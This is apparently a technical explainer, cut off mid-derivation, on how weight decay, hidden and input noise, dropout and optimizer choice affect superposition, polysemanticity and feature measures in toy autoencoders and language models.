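# How training noise, dropout and weight decay affect superposition and polysemanticity

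## Superposition, polysemanticity and how each is measured

Superposition and polysemanticity are properties of how artificial neural networks store information. A network passes its input through layers of neurons, simple units that each output a number called an activation. Together, the neurons in a layer represent features, which are properties of the input, such as a text being in French or an image containing a floppy ear. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, which for most purposes means more features than neurons. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features. Both properties make it harder for interpretability researchers to work out what a trained network computes, because the individual neurons they examine respond to mixtures of concepts.

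Networks acquire superposition and polysemanticity in training, which adjusts the weights (the strengths of the connections between units) step by step to lower a loss, a measure of error. Engineers start every run from random weights. They also routinely shrink the weights, switch neurons off at random (dropout), add noise, or penalize large activations, mostly to stop the network from memorizing its training data. How these choices affect superposition and polysemanticity depends on what is measured. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that dropout lowered the number of features in small networks, although earlier work by Simon Marshall and Jan Kirchner had linked it to more polysemanticity. Both can be right, because the number of features a layer holds, whether those features line up with single neurons, and how many neurons carry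 each feature are three different things.

### The toy autoencoder

Nobody has a list of the true features of a large network, so in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they chose. Their basic model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct it.

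The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is active with a small probability q. When inactive it is zero, and when active it takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its mean square s is 1/3. The network multiplies x by a weight matrix W to get m hidden activations, h = Wx, with m smaller than n. It then rebuilds the input with the same matrix turned on its side:

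x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of adjustable offsets, the biases, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that feature i occupies in the hidden layer. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

The entries of WᵀW determine how well the network reconstructs its input features. Each diagonal entry aᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² measures how strongly the network reproduces feature i (1 for full strength, 0 for a feature it ignores). Each off-diagonal entry Wᵢ·Wⱼ measures how much the directions for features i and j overlap, and therefore how much feature j leaks into the output for feature i, which is called interference.

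Suppose for a moment that the model had no ReLU. Elhage and colleagues show that the loss then behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − aᵢ)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the left-hand sum rewards the network for representing features and the right-hand sum charges it for overlap. In this linear model the charge always eats up the reward once the network tries to hold more than m features, so it keeps the m most important ones at right angles to each other and drops the rest.

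The ReLU can remove interference between features. When only feature j is active, the output for any other feature i should be zero, but before the ReLU it is (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ. If the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative, the ReLU turns this into exactly zero. If the overlap is positive but small, a slightly negative bias can bring the sum below zero, so the ReLU again outputs zero. Serious errors mostly occur when several overlapping features are active together, which is rare when features are sparse.

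The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case. Let two features, each independently 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, share a single neuron with weights +1 and −1. The decoder maps a positive activation to the first feature and a negative activation to the second. It fails only when both features are active and cancel, which happens with probability q². It then misses both, so the expected error is 2q². Giving the neuron to one feature and always outputting zero for the other has an expected error of q. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever q is below 1/2, and at q = 0.05 its error is one tenth as large. Sparsity favors overlap because the benefit of representing a feature scales with how often it occurs, while the error from overlap scales with how often two features coincide.

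Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features in two neurons. When all five features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

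In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. When one feature is active at strength 1, the five outputs before bias and ReLU are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the two negative outputs to zero. A negative bias reduces the 0.31s but also lowers the active feature's output, so the trained weight vectors are slightly longer than 1 to compensate. If all five features are active at equal strength, their directions add up to zero and the hidden layer is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could recover them. With q = 0.05, that happens about three times in ten million inputs.

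Chance affected the results in this two-neuron model. Gradient descent, the standard training method, often got stuck in worse arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

### Three quantities that move separately

The pentagon illustrates the number of features held, with five in a space where only two would fit at right angles. A feature needs more than a direction to count as held. Under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy. The result depends heavily on the decoder. For the two features sharing one neuron, the ReLU decoder explains nearly 95% of each feature's variance at q = 0.05, whereas the best linear decoder explains half of it however rare the features become. A researcher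 who looks for features with linear probes may therefore conclude that a feature is missing when the network can decode it.

Basis alignment means that each feature direction matches a single neuron. If two neurons represent two features, one each, W is the identity matrix and each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating this code by 45 degrees turns feature 1 into (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 into (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron now responds to both features and is polysemantic. The two directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere and there is no superposition. Rotating back recovers the original code. Superposition forces some neurons to be polysemantic because there are more features than neurons, but polysemanticity does not imply superposition. Neurons can also be polysemantic because features land on the same neuron by accident, even though spare neurons are available.

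*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) draws the same contrast between rotated and overlapping directions, then sets the rotated kind aside. That is reasonable for a study of superposition, but a study of training choices needs to cover both kinds.

Redundancy is the number of neurons that carry one feature. A feature on one neuron with weight 1 has a = 1, and so does a feature spread over four neurons with weight 1/2 each, since 4 × (1/2)² = 1. The two are equivalent as long as all the neurons work. Deleting one of its neurons removes the first feature entirely but leaves the second at three quarters of its strength.

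Redundancy does not require polysemanticity. If two features each have their own pair of neurons, every neuron represents one feature and both features survive the loss of any one neuron, but this uses four neurons for two features. The 45-degree code spreads two features over only two neurons, but it protects them poorly against the loss of a neuron. If one is deleted, each feature is recovered at half strength, with an equally large contribution from the other feature.

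### What makes single neurons special

The toy autoencoder's loss is the same for the aligned code and the rotated one. Replacing W with OW, for any rotation O of the hidden layer, leaves every output and error unchanged, because the output depends on the weights only through WᵀW, and (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. If the random starting weights favour no direction, as with Gaussian weights, then plain gradient descent on this loss favours none either. Even two features in two neurons will therefore almost always end up at an angle to the neuron axes, with both neurons polysemantic.

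So only something that acts on neurons individually can create or destroy basis alignment, and the obvious candidate is an activation function on the hidden layer. When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU there and trained ten features in five neurons, the features aligned with the neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron in use represented one feature. As features became active less often, one group of neurons after another became polysemantic, until each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Each solution they show is the best of 1,000 trained models, so a typical run is messier. They also warn that the hidden ReLU doesn't help this network and that training gets around it where possible, for instance by using biases to keep every neuron in the function's linear range.

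A layer of this sort has what researchers call a privileged basis, which means there is some incentive for features to align with neurons. Enough sparsity can overwhelm that incentive. The neuron axes themselves are not its source. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested activation functions whose special directions mostly did not coincide with the neuron axes, and found that the representations aligned with the directions of the function.

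The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can also favor particular coordinates. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every layer reads from and writes to a shared channel called the residual stream. In theory its coordinates should be arbitrary, but in practice some of them stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally attributed this to Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales the update for each coordinate separately, and ruled out layer normalization and the finite precision of computer arithmetic. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains the mechanism with a thought experiment. If you rotate the parameter space, train, and then undo the rotation, stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives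 a different one. Reports of experiments on noise or weight decay therefore need to state the optimizer, since Adam may itself add some alignment with the coordinates.

### The measures and what they leave out

The simplest measure, from Elhage and colleagues, is the number of dimensions per feature, m/‖W‖²_F. The squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖²_F is the sum of all squared weights, which equals the sum of the aᵢ. If every a is close to 0 or 1, this sum is roughly the number of features represented, and the ratio falls as the network packs in more of them. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, the ratio plateaued at 1 and at 1/2 as the features became sparser. A ratio of 1/2 is the value for features arranged in opposite pairs. The ratio cannot distinguish a network that represents fewer features from one that represents them more weakly. If every a in the pentagon shrinks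 from 1 to 0.8, the ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.5, just as it would if the network had dropped a feature.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) instead measures the share of features whose norm ‖Wᵢ‖ exceeds 1/2. Liu, Liu and Gore justify this threshold by noting that the norms in their trained models, which had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 neurons, clustered near 0 and 1. The share should be about m/n without superposition, and it approaches 1 under strong superposition. Mild shrinking of the norms doesn't change the share, but shrinking that pushes many of them below 1/2 would look like a sudden collapse. The share also doesn't account for overlap, so a feature with too much interference to be useful still counts as represented.

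Feature capacity, due to Scherlis and colleagues, does take overlap into account:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The capacity of feature i runs from 0 to 1 and gives the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, a member of an opposite pair 1/2, and a corner of the pentagon 2/5. Shi and colleagues show that capacity is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality. The capacities of all features together cannot exceed m. Their total measures how fully the network uses its space, not how many features share it. For example, two separate features in two neurons and five in a pentagon both add up to 2. Capacity also stays the same when all of W shrinks or rotates. That makes it a good complement to the Frobenius ratio, but it also means that a network whose weights had all decayed to a hundredth of their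 size would have the same capacity as before.

The formulas give the following readings when five features compete for two neurons.

| Code | Features held | m/‖W‖²_F | Share with norm above 1/2 | Capacity of each held feature | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, one per neuron | 2 | 1 | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| The same, rotated by 45° | 2 | 1 | 40% | 1 | 2 |
| Pentagon, a = 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 100% | 0.4 | 2 |
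| Pentagon, a = 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.4 | 2 |

All three measures require knowing the true features, so they work only on toy models. For real networks, Bereska and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wider network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. They compute each direction's share pᵢ of the total SAE activation, take the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and define the number of effective features as F = exp(H). Ten directions with equal shares give F = 10. If one direction takes 90% of the activation and ten others take 1% each, F is only about 1.7. They measure superposition as F/m, where m is the number of neurons, so a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

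To test the method, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and 5 neurons, and fitted an SAE to each. F computed from the SAE correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy weights, while the Frobenius measure failed badly when applied to SAE weights. This is encouraging, but the reference values come from the same kind of entropy calculation, so the test shows that little information is lost by using the SAE, not that F counts features. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 SAE directions were active but F was 5,600, because rare directions contribute little. A training choice that only made activation more uneven would therefore lower F without removing any features. F also depends on the SAE's settings, and when the sparsity penalty was too weak, it kept growing as the SAE got wider. For this reason, they recommend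 comparing networks measured with identical settings and not reading much into absolute values.

Researchers use kurtosis to measure basis alignment, which the measures above don't detect. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a centred quantity divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and much higher for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large, which is how a neuron devoted to one sparse feature behaves. If a feature is +1 or −1 with total probability 0.05 and zero otherwise, a neuron that carries it alone has a kurtosis of 20. Rotating two such features by 45 degrees lowers each neuron's kurtosis to 11.5, and mixing in more features moves it closer to 3.

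However, kurtosis also rises when features become rarer, and across a layer it rises when some neurons have a larger scale than others. Putting all neurons on the same scale and then comparing the layer with random rotations of itself corrects for both. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) applies this test to the weights of a linear readout rather than to activations, and counts kurtosis as raised only if it exceeds the mean of ten random rotations by 1.96 standard deviations. Kurtosis used this way differs from the kurtosis in Scherlis and colleagues, which describes the input features. In their model, features share dimensions only if that kurtosis is above 3, so a high value favours superposition and has no bearing on alignment.

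None of these is a standard measure of redundancy. For example, copying a feature onto two neurons does not change either neuron's kurtosis. A direct way to test for redundancy is to delete neurons and check which features can still be read from the rest.

### The training choices

Dropout sets each neuron's activation to zero with probability p on every training step and multiplies the remaining activations by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average activation unchanged. After training, the network uses all its neurons.

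Additive noise is a random number, usually Gaussian, added to each input or activation during training. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, rotating the hidden layer doesn't change its distribution, so unlike dropout, it doesn't favor the neuron directions over others.

An L1 penalty adds a term to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the absolute values of some activations or weights. Its pull towards zero is as strong for small values as for large ones, which drives many values to exactly zero. The penalty also favours aligning features with individual neurons. For the two features in two neurons, the absolute weights sum to 2 in the aligned code and to about 2.83 in the rotated one.

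Weight decay multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 on each step, w ← w − ηγw, where η is the step size and γ is the strength of the decay. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding an L2 penalty to the loss, equal to γ/2 times the sum of squared weights. That sum is 2 in both the aligned and the rotated code, so weight decay by itself doesn't affect alignment. The sum is also ‖W‖²_F, the denominator of the dimensions-per-feature ratio, so weight decay directly changes that ratio even if no feature disappears.

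## Weight decay: a fixed price on every feature represented

In the toy autoencoder, weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, which equals Σaᵢ, the sum of the feature strengths. Every feature therefore adds the same penalty per unit of strength, but the benefit of reproducing a feature grows with how often it occurs. As a result, weight decay weakens rare features most and removes those below a certain frequency.

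### The threshold for a single feature

Take one feature that overlaps with no other, and hold its bias at zero. It is active with probability q, has mean square s when active, and appears in the output at strength a. The expected squared error is qs(1 − a)². The feature needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector, each with squared length a, and decay of strength γ adds γa/2 for each of them. Training then minimizes

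qs(1 − a)² + γa

Setting the derivative −2qs(1 − a) + γ to zero gives

a = 1 − γ/(2qs)

as long as q is above γ/(2s). For rarer features the minimum is at a = 0, so the network doesn't represent them at all. (The toy autoencoder uses one matrix as both encoder and decoder. If the optimizer charges for that matrix only once, the price halves, and γ/2 replaces γ in these formulas.)

This is a calculation from the model, not an experimental result. With s = 1/3 and γ = 0.01, a feature active in 10% of inputs has a = 0.85, one active in 2% has a = 0.25, and any feature active in less than 1.5% of inputs disappears.

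L2 penalties usually shrink values without making them zero, but this one can remove a feature because a is a product of two weights. The penalty is quadratic in the weights but linear in a, so it pushes a toward zero equally hard for weak and strong features, much as an L1 penalty would. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) proved this for autoencoders without a ReLU in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*. When they penalized the encoder and decoder separately, as weight decay does, the formula above described the minimum. When they penalized the product of the two matrices instead, they got 1/(1 + γ/(2qs)), which never reaches zero.

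| Frequency q | a, penalty on encoder and decoder | a, penalty on their product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.40 |

Kunin and colleagues' theorem covers many features at once. It applies to the principal directions of the data, which are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. When features are independent and have different variances, these directions are the features themselves.

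Weight decay first removes the features that a layer can represent only through superposition. A layer with m neurons can give the m most valuable features a dimension each, and it needs superposition only for the rest. If all features have the same s and importance, the rest are the rarer ones. Suppose a layer with two neurons could represent five features, with frequencies 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.012 and 0.01. At γ = 0.01, three of them are above the threshold of 0.015, so the layer is still in superposition. At γ = 0.04, the threshold rises to 0.06 and only two features remain, so each can have its own neuron. In general, superposition ends once γ exceeds 2s times the frequency of feature number m + 1. Increasing γ further starts to remove features that could have had their own neuron.

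This argument ignores interference, which also raises the loss when features are independent, so a real network should drop features slightly earlier. The argument also relies on features differing in frequency. If they are all equally common, they all cross the threshold together, and weight decay either weakens them all or removes them all.

Sparsity still reduces interference between overlapping features, but it also reduces the benefit of representing each feature, in proportion to q, while the weight decay penalty stays fixed. With decay, superposition therefore favours features that are rare enough to overlap with little interference but common enough that the benefit of representing them outweighs the penalty on their weights.

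### Tuning superposition with decay

Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. In their smaller autoencoders, which had 1,000 features, an average of one feature was active per input, and active features took values distributed uniformly between 0 and 2, so s = 4/3. The frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, and they tried 17 values of α, from 0 (all features equally common) to 2 (the second feature a quarter as common as the first).

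For each α they tried ten values of γ between −1 and 1. Positive values shrink the weights in the usual way. Negative values don't simply reverse this, which would make the weights grow without limit. Instead they pull the length of each feature's vector towards 1:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η|γ|(1/‖Wᵢ‖ − 1)Wᵢ

With negative γ, nearly all features had a norm above 1/2, even though there were at least ten times as many features as neurons. As γ increased, the share of features above 1/2 fell smoothly to about m/n, or roughly one feature per neuron. This pattern held across the range of α. The features that kept norms above 1/2 tended to be the more common ones, as the threshold calculation predicts.

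The negative half of this range is weaker evidence than it looks, because negative decay pulls norms towards 1. That directly raises the share of features with norm above 1/2, whether or not the network can decode them. The networks trained this way did reconstruct their inputs better than those trained with positive decay, so the extra features were of some use. But the sweep's ten evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 don't include zero, and the closest are about −0.11 and 0.11. The sweep therefore compares decay with an artificial push towards unit norm, and doesn't show the effect of turning decay off.

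Positive values of γ are closer to normal practice. Liu and colleagues compared WᵀW with the ideal for no superposition, in which the m most common features are at right angles with norm 1 and all others are zero. The trained networks came closest to this ideal at γ near 0.5, and only when α was above 1. Weaker decay could leave some superposition in place, while stronger decay could suppress features that the network had room to represent perfectly. The reconstruction error is also consistent with decay removing whole features. With positive γ, it was close to 4/3 times the summed frequencies of the features with norm below 1/2, which is the error of a network that ignores those features and reproduces the rest perfectly.

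A second set of networks had 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 neurons. At γ = −1 they represented every feature by the norm criterion, and at γ = 0.1 they represented about as many features as they had neurons. Both results held whether feature frequencies fell exponentially, as a power law, or linearly. At γ = −1, the error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of neurons for all three distributions, with fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01. At γ = 0.1, the error followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

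Liu and colleagues conclude that superposition helps performance and suggest that encouraging it could let smaller language models match larger ones. If they are right, using weight decay to make a network easier to interpret would reduce its accuracy, because the network would get simpler by discarding information.

### Why γ means something else in AdamW

The threshold formula fails badly when applied to these networks with their own γ. In the runs with straight-line frequencies, the most common feature was active in about one input in 5,000. At γ = 0.1, the formula predicts that an L2 penalty would remove every feature active in less than about 2% of inputs, even if the penalty counted the shared matrix only once. The network should therefore have represented no features, but it represented about one per neuron.

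The difference comes from the optimizer. Liu and colleagues used a modified version of AdamW, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter's variant of Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. An L2 penalty adds γw to the gradient before this division, so Adam rescales the penalty too. AdamW rescales only the gradient of the loss, then applies the decay separately by shrinking the weight by ηγw.

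Suppose two weights both equal 0.5 and γ is 0.01, so the penalty adds 0.005 to each gradient. The loss gradient is typically 0.1 for the first weight and 0.001 for the second. With Adam and an L2 penalty, the penalty moves the first weight by about 0.05η per step and the second by almost η. With AdamW, it moves both by 0.005η.

A rare feature produces small gradients on average, so an L2 penalty easily outweighs them. AdamW scales up these gradients but not the decay, which helps rare features survive. Whether one survives depends more on how consistent its gradient is from step to step than on how large the gradient is. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that decay still removes rare features first under AdamW, but at values of γ that the L2 formula can't predict. A reported decay strength is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the optimizer.

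### What the language models show

Liu and colleagues also looked for superposition in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with up to about 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the output head, the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for each token. They concluded that the models are in strong superposition, because the models have tens of thousands of tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, and no token's vector had a norm near zero. The squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the width-dependent part of the loss fell as m to the power −0.91.

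This is reasonable evidence that output heads hold more token directions than they have dimensions, but we can't infer much from it about earlier layers. A model needs a usable vector for every token it may have to predict, and random directions in m dimensions would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. Shi and colleagues likewise note that the measurements support one interpretation of the head but don't show what makes loss fall with size throughout the network.

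The measurements also don't isolate the effect of weight decay, because Liu and colleagues used the models as their developers released them. They point out that language models reach strong superposition without any artificial push towards unit norm. They speculate that the training loss is responsible, since a language model lowers its loss by giving even unimportant tokens a nonzero vector that overlaps negatively with the others. If so, weight decay strong enough to end superposition in an autoencoder might not end it in a language model.

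### Features that occur together

The features in these autoencoders occur independently, so overlap between them can only do harm. When features occur together, as many do in real data, weight decay can increase their overlap.

Suppose two features are always active together and at the same strength x. Giving each its own neuron requires a total squared norm of 2. If they instead share one direction, each with a = 1/2, each output receives x/2 from its own feature and x/2 from the other, which add up to the correct value, x. The total squared norm is then only 1, so weight decay favours the shared arrangement.

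*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in text. It used the same ReLU autoencoder, but each of the 10,000 features was the presence of a common word in a passage from Wikipedia. If the network uses the ReLU to remove overlap as noise, its weights need a squared norm of about 1 per word, or about 10,000 in total. If it keeps only the m directions along which the data vary most, the total is m. For a network with 800 neurons, the second solution's weight decay penalty is less than a tenth as large. That solution is accurate only to the extent that the words' co-occurrence follows a small number of patterns, which Prieto and colleagues argue is approximately true of text.

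In their trained networks, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when there were 200 neurons. With 800 neurons the clusters weakened, and adding weight decay brought them back. This evidence comes mostly from two-dimensional maps made with UMAP, which can distort distances and don't show how many features the network holds. But the result matches the calculation, and it complicates the claim that decay reduces superposition, because decay encourages overlap between features that occur together even as it discourages overlap between unrelated features by dropping the rare ones.

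It can also distort measures based on norms. If five features always occur together and share a direction, each has a = 0.2 and a norm of 0.45. The network reconstructs all five perfectly, but none of them is included in the share of features with norm above 1/2. Prieto and colleagues found a less extreme case in words related to the Beatles. In real passages, their autoencoder explained over half the variance for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, but it could barely reconstruct any of these words when given that word alone. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of that word.

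### Decay and alignment with neurons

In a layer without its own nonlinearity, a uniform L2 penalty can't align features with neurons, because rotating the layer doesn't change the penalty. It does rule out stretching and skewing, as Kunin and colleagues describe. Without the penalty, a linear decoder can undo any invertible transformation of the hidden layer, so all the transformed versions have the same loss. With it, the encoder and decoder become transposes of each other, and only rotations and reflections remain free. AdamW's separate decay step doesn't favor any rotation either, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor.

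*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proves that if each neuron in a linear autoencoder has a different decay strength, instead of all sharing the same one, each neuron carries one principal direction at the minimum of the loss. The neuron with the weakest decay carries the direction with the most variance. These directions match the underlying features only if the features are uncorrelated and differ in variance.

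In a layer with ReLU neurons, even uniform decay acts on neurons individually. A neuron with incoming weights u and outgoing weights v contributes v·ReLU(u·x) to the next layer. Multiplying u by a positive number and dividing v by the same number doesn't change this contribution, so training can rescale the two until the penalty is as small as possible. The minimum follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which Kunin and colleagues use for linear layers:

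(γ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) ≥ γ‖u‖‖v‖

The two sides are equal when u and v have the same length. The weight decay penalty is then γ times the sum of ‖u‖‖v‖ over all neurons, which is an L1 penalty on the strength of whole neurons. Like other L1 penalties, it can drive some neurons' strengths to exactly zero.

Weight decay can favour aligning features with neurons. Suppose a layer has to pass on two features, x₁ and x₂, that are never negative. With one neuron per feature, the penalty is 2γ. If the layer instead represents their sum and difference, it needs one neuron for (x₁ + x₂)/√2 but two for (x₁ − x₂)/√2, because the difference can have either sign and a ReLU discards negative values. The penalty is then 3γ.

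Biases can avoid this problem. If the features lie between 0 and 1, adding a bias of about 0.71 to the difference keeps it from going negative, and the next layer can subtract the constant again. The rotated code then needs only two neurons and has a penalty of 2γ, the same as the aligned code. Researchers often exclude biases from weight decay, as Liu and colleagues did, in which case the biases add no penalty. Kunin and colleagues analysed only linear layers. The ReLU examples here are calculations, so they show that decay can favour alignment but not how often it does in practice.

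Weight decay doesn't discourage redundancy either. A feature spread over four neurons with weights of 1/2 incurs the same penalty as one carried by a single neuron with weights of 1.

### Memorization and generalization

Networks trained on small arithmetic problems sometimes memorize their training examples first and then, much later, suddenly learn to solve new ones, which is called grokking. A general rule may need less weight than a list of memorized answers, so one might expect weight decay to drive this change and reduce the number of features along the way.

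Bereska and colleagues measured effective features in a network with 48 hidden neurons as it learned to add two numbers modulo 53, training on 40% of all possible pairs. The number of effective features dropped sharply just as the network began to generalize. They interpret this as a switch from many overlapping features that store individual answers to a compact representation of the rule. The local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity, declined more smoothly over training, but its correlation with the feature count was 0.91.

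However, Bereska and colleagues didn't vary weight decay in this experiment. They kept it at 0.0002 and used a single random seed, so we can't tell whether decay caused the drop, or whether stronger decay would have made it larger or earlier. Part of the drop could also reflect activation becoming less even across the SAE directions.

One experiment did vary weight decay during a similar transition, though in a toy autoencoder. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) trained a two-neuron network on limited samples of data with 10,000 sparse features. With few training examples, the network spread the examples around a polygon, in effect memorizing them. With many examples, it represented five of the true features as a pentagon.

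One proposed explanation was that decay limits the size of the weights, so a network can memorize only so many examples before it has to learn features. If so, stronger decay should make the network switch from memorizing to learning features at a smaller dataset size. Adam Jermyn tested this in a comment published with the article by training networks at several decay strengths, and they all switched at the same dataset size. How often each feature appeared mattered more. His networks learned general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data.

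Jermyn's result weakens the case that decay causes such transitions, but it comes from two neurons and artificial data, a much simpler setting than a network that has to compute something. Liu et al. and Prieto et al. also varied decay only in autoencoders. Comparable sweeps in networks trained on a task appear scarce. A useful one would train the same network at several decay strengths, with the optimizer fixed, and compare feature counts using identical SAE settings.

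## Noise added to activations, inputs, labels and gradients

Random noise in the hidden layer of the toy autoencoder works much like weight decay. It adds an error for every represented feature, even when the feature is inactive, so rare features are again the first to stop being worth representing. But a network has more ways to reduce the effect of noise than of weight decay. It can learn negative biases, and if its encoder and decoder are separate, it can make its activations so large that the noise hardly matters.

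### Hidden noise in the toy autoencoder

Suppose training adds independent Gaussian noise ε with variance σ² to each hidden neuron, so that h = Wx + ε. The output for feature i then contains the extra term Wᵢ·ε, which has variance σ²‖Wᵢ‖² = σ²a. When the feature is active and its output is well above zero, this noise passes through the ReLU and adds σ²a to the expected squared error. When the feature is inactive and the bias is zero, the ReLU removes the negative half of the noise, so the expected squared error rises by only σ²a/2.

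A rare feature is inactive on nearly every input, so its expected error is approximately

qs(1 − a)² + σ²a/2

This is the formula for weight decay with γ = σ²/2. The minimum is at a = 1 − σ²/(4qs), and features with a frequency q below about σ²/(4s) aren't worth storing. With σ = 0.1 and s = 1/3, the cutoff is q = 0.0075. A feature active in 5% of inputs keeps a strength of 0.85, while one active in 1% keeps only 0.25.

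Like the threshold for weight decay, this is a calculation rather than an experimental result. It is also approximate, because the signal is weaker than the noise close to the cutoff and the ReLU turns some of the noise into a small positive output. The true minimum therefore lies slightly above zero.

Like weight decay, Gaussian noise gives no advantage to redundancy or to aligned features over rotated ones, because the error it adds depends on the weights only through a. Independent noise with any other distribution changes when the hidden layer rotates, so it can affect which features share a neuron.

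A negative bias makes the noise much less harmful. For the feature at the cutoff, with q = 0.0075 and σ = 0.1, the expected error per input is 0.0025 if the network ignores the feature. If the network represents it at full strength, the error is about 0.0050 with zero bias, 0.0009 with a bias of −0.1, and 0.0004 with a bias of −0.2. The bias lowers the output when the feature is active, which is rare, and blocks most of the noise the rest of the time. A network that can learn its biases should therefore keep many features that it would drop according to the zero-bias formula. The negative bias also blocks small positive interference, so mild noise may do little to discourage superposition.

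### Drowning out the noise

The toy autoencoder uses one matrix as both encoder and decoder, so it can't enlarge its hidden activations without also enlarging its outputs. Most networks have separate matrices, so multiplying every encoder weight by ten and dividing every decoder weight by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the squared error from hidden noise to a hundredth. Without a limit on the weights, training can keep rescaling them until the noise has almost no effect. This rescaling doesn't reduce the effect of dropout, because its noise grows in proportion to the activations.

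Weight decay closes the escape route by penalizing large encoder weights. If an L2 penalty of strength γ applies to both matrices, the cheapest way to represent a feature at strength a under noise has a total cost of

a√(γ(γ + σ²))

With γ = 0.001 and no noise, the cost is 0.001 per unit of strength, and the network drops features active in less than 0.15% of inputs. Noise of σ = 0.1 raises the cost to 0.0033 and the cutoff to 0.5%. As γ goes to zero, so does the cost, however strong the noise. Hidden noise therefore multiplies the effect of weight decay in a network with separate matrices, and has little lasting effect without it. (This again assumes zero bias and plain gradient descent.)

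Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) observed this escape in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*. When they injected noise only before the second or third layer of a three-layer image classifier, the weights and biases in the earlier layers became very large during training, which made the activations so large that the noise barely affected them. Noise on the input is harder to avoid, because enlarging the first layer's weights amplifies the noise as much as the signal.

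### Input noise and sparse neurons

Most of Bricken and colleagues' experiments used noise on the input. Their main network was an autoencoder with a single hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons and separate encoder and decoder matrices. They trained it on 50,000 small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its input was either the 3,072 pixel values of an image or a 256-number summary of the image from another network. They added Gaussian noise to the input, with standard deviations from 0.05 to 10, and trained the network to reconstruct the clean version.

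This hidden layer is wider than its input, whereas the toy autoencoder's hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are features. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how features are distributed across neurons than about how many features fit into a narrow layer.

To explain the results, Bricken and colleagues worked out how the noise changes the average loss. For output i, let rᵢ be the error the network would make without noise, ηⱼ the change that the noise causes in hidden neuron j, and Dᵢⱼ the decoder weight from that neuron to the output. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

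rᵢ² − 2rᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ E[ηⱼ] + Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ² E[ηⱼ²] + Σ_{j≠k} DᵢⱼDᵢₖ E[ηⱼηₖ]

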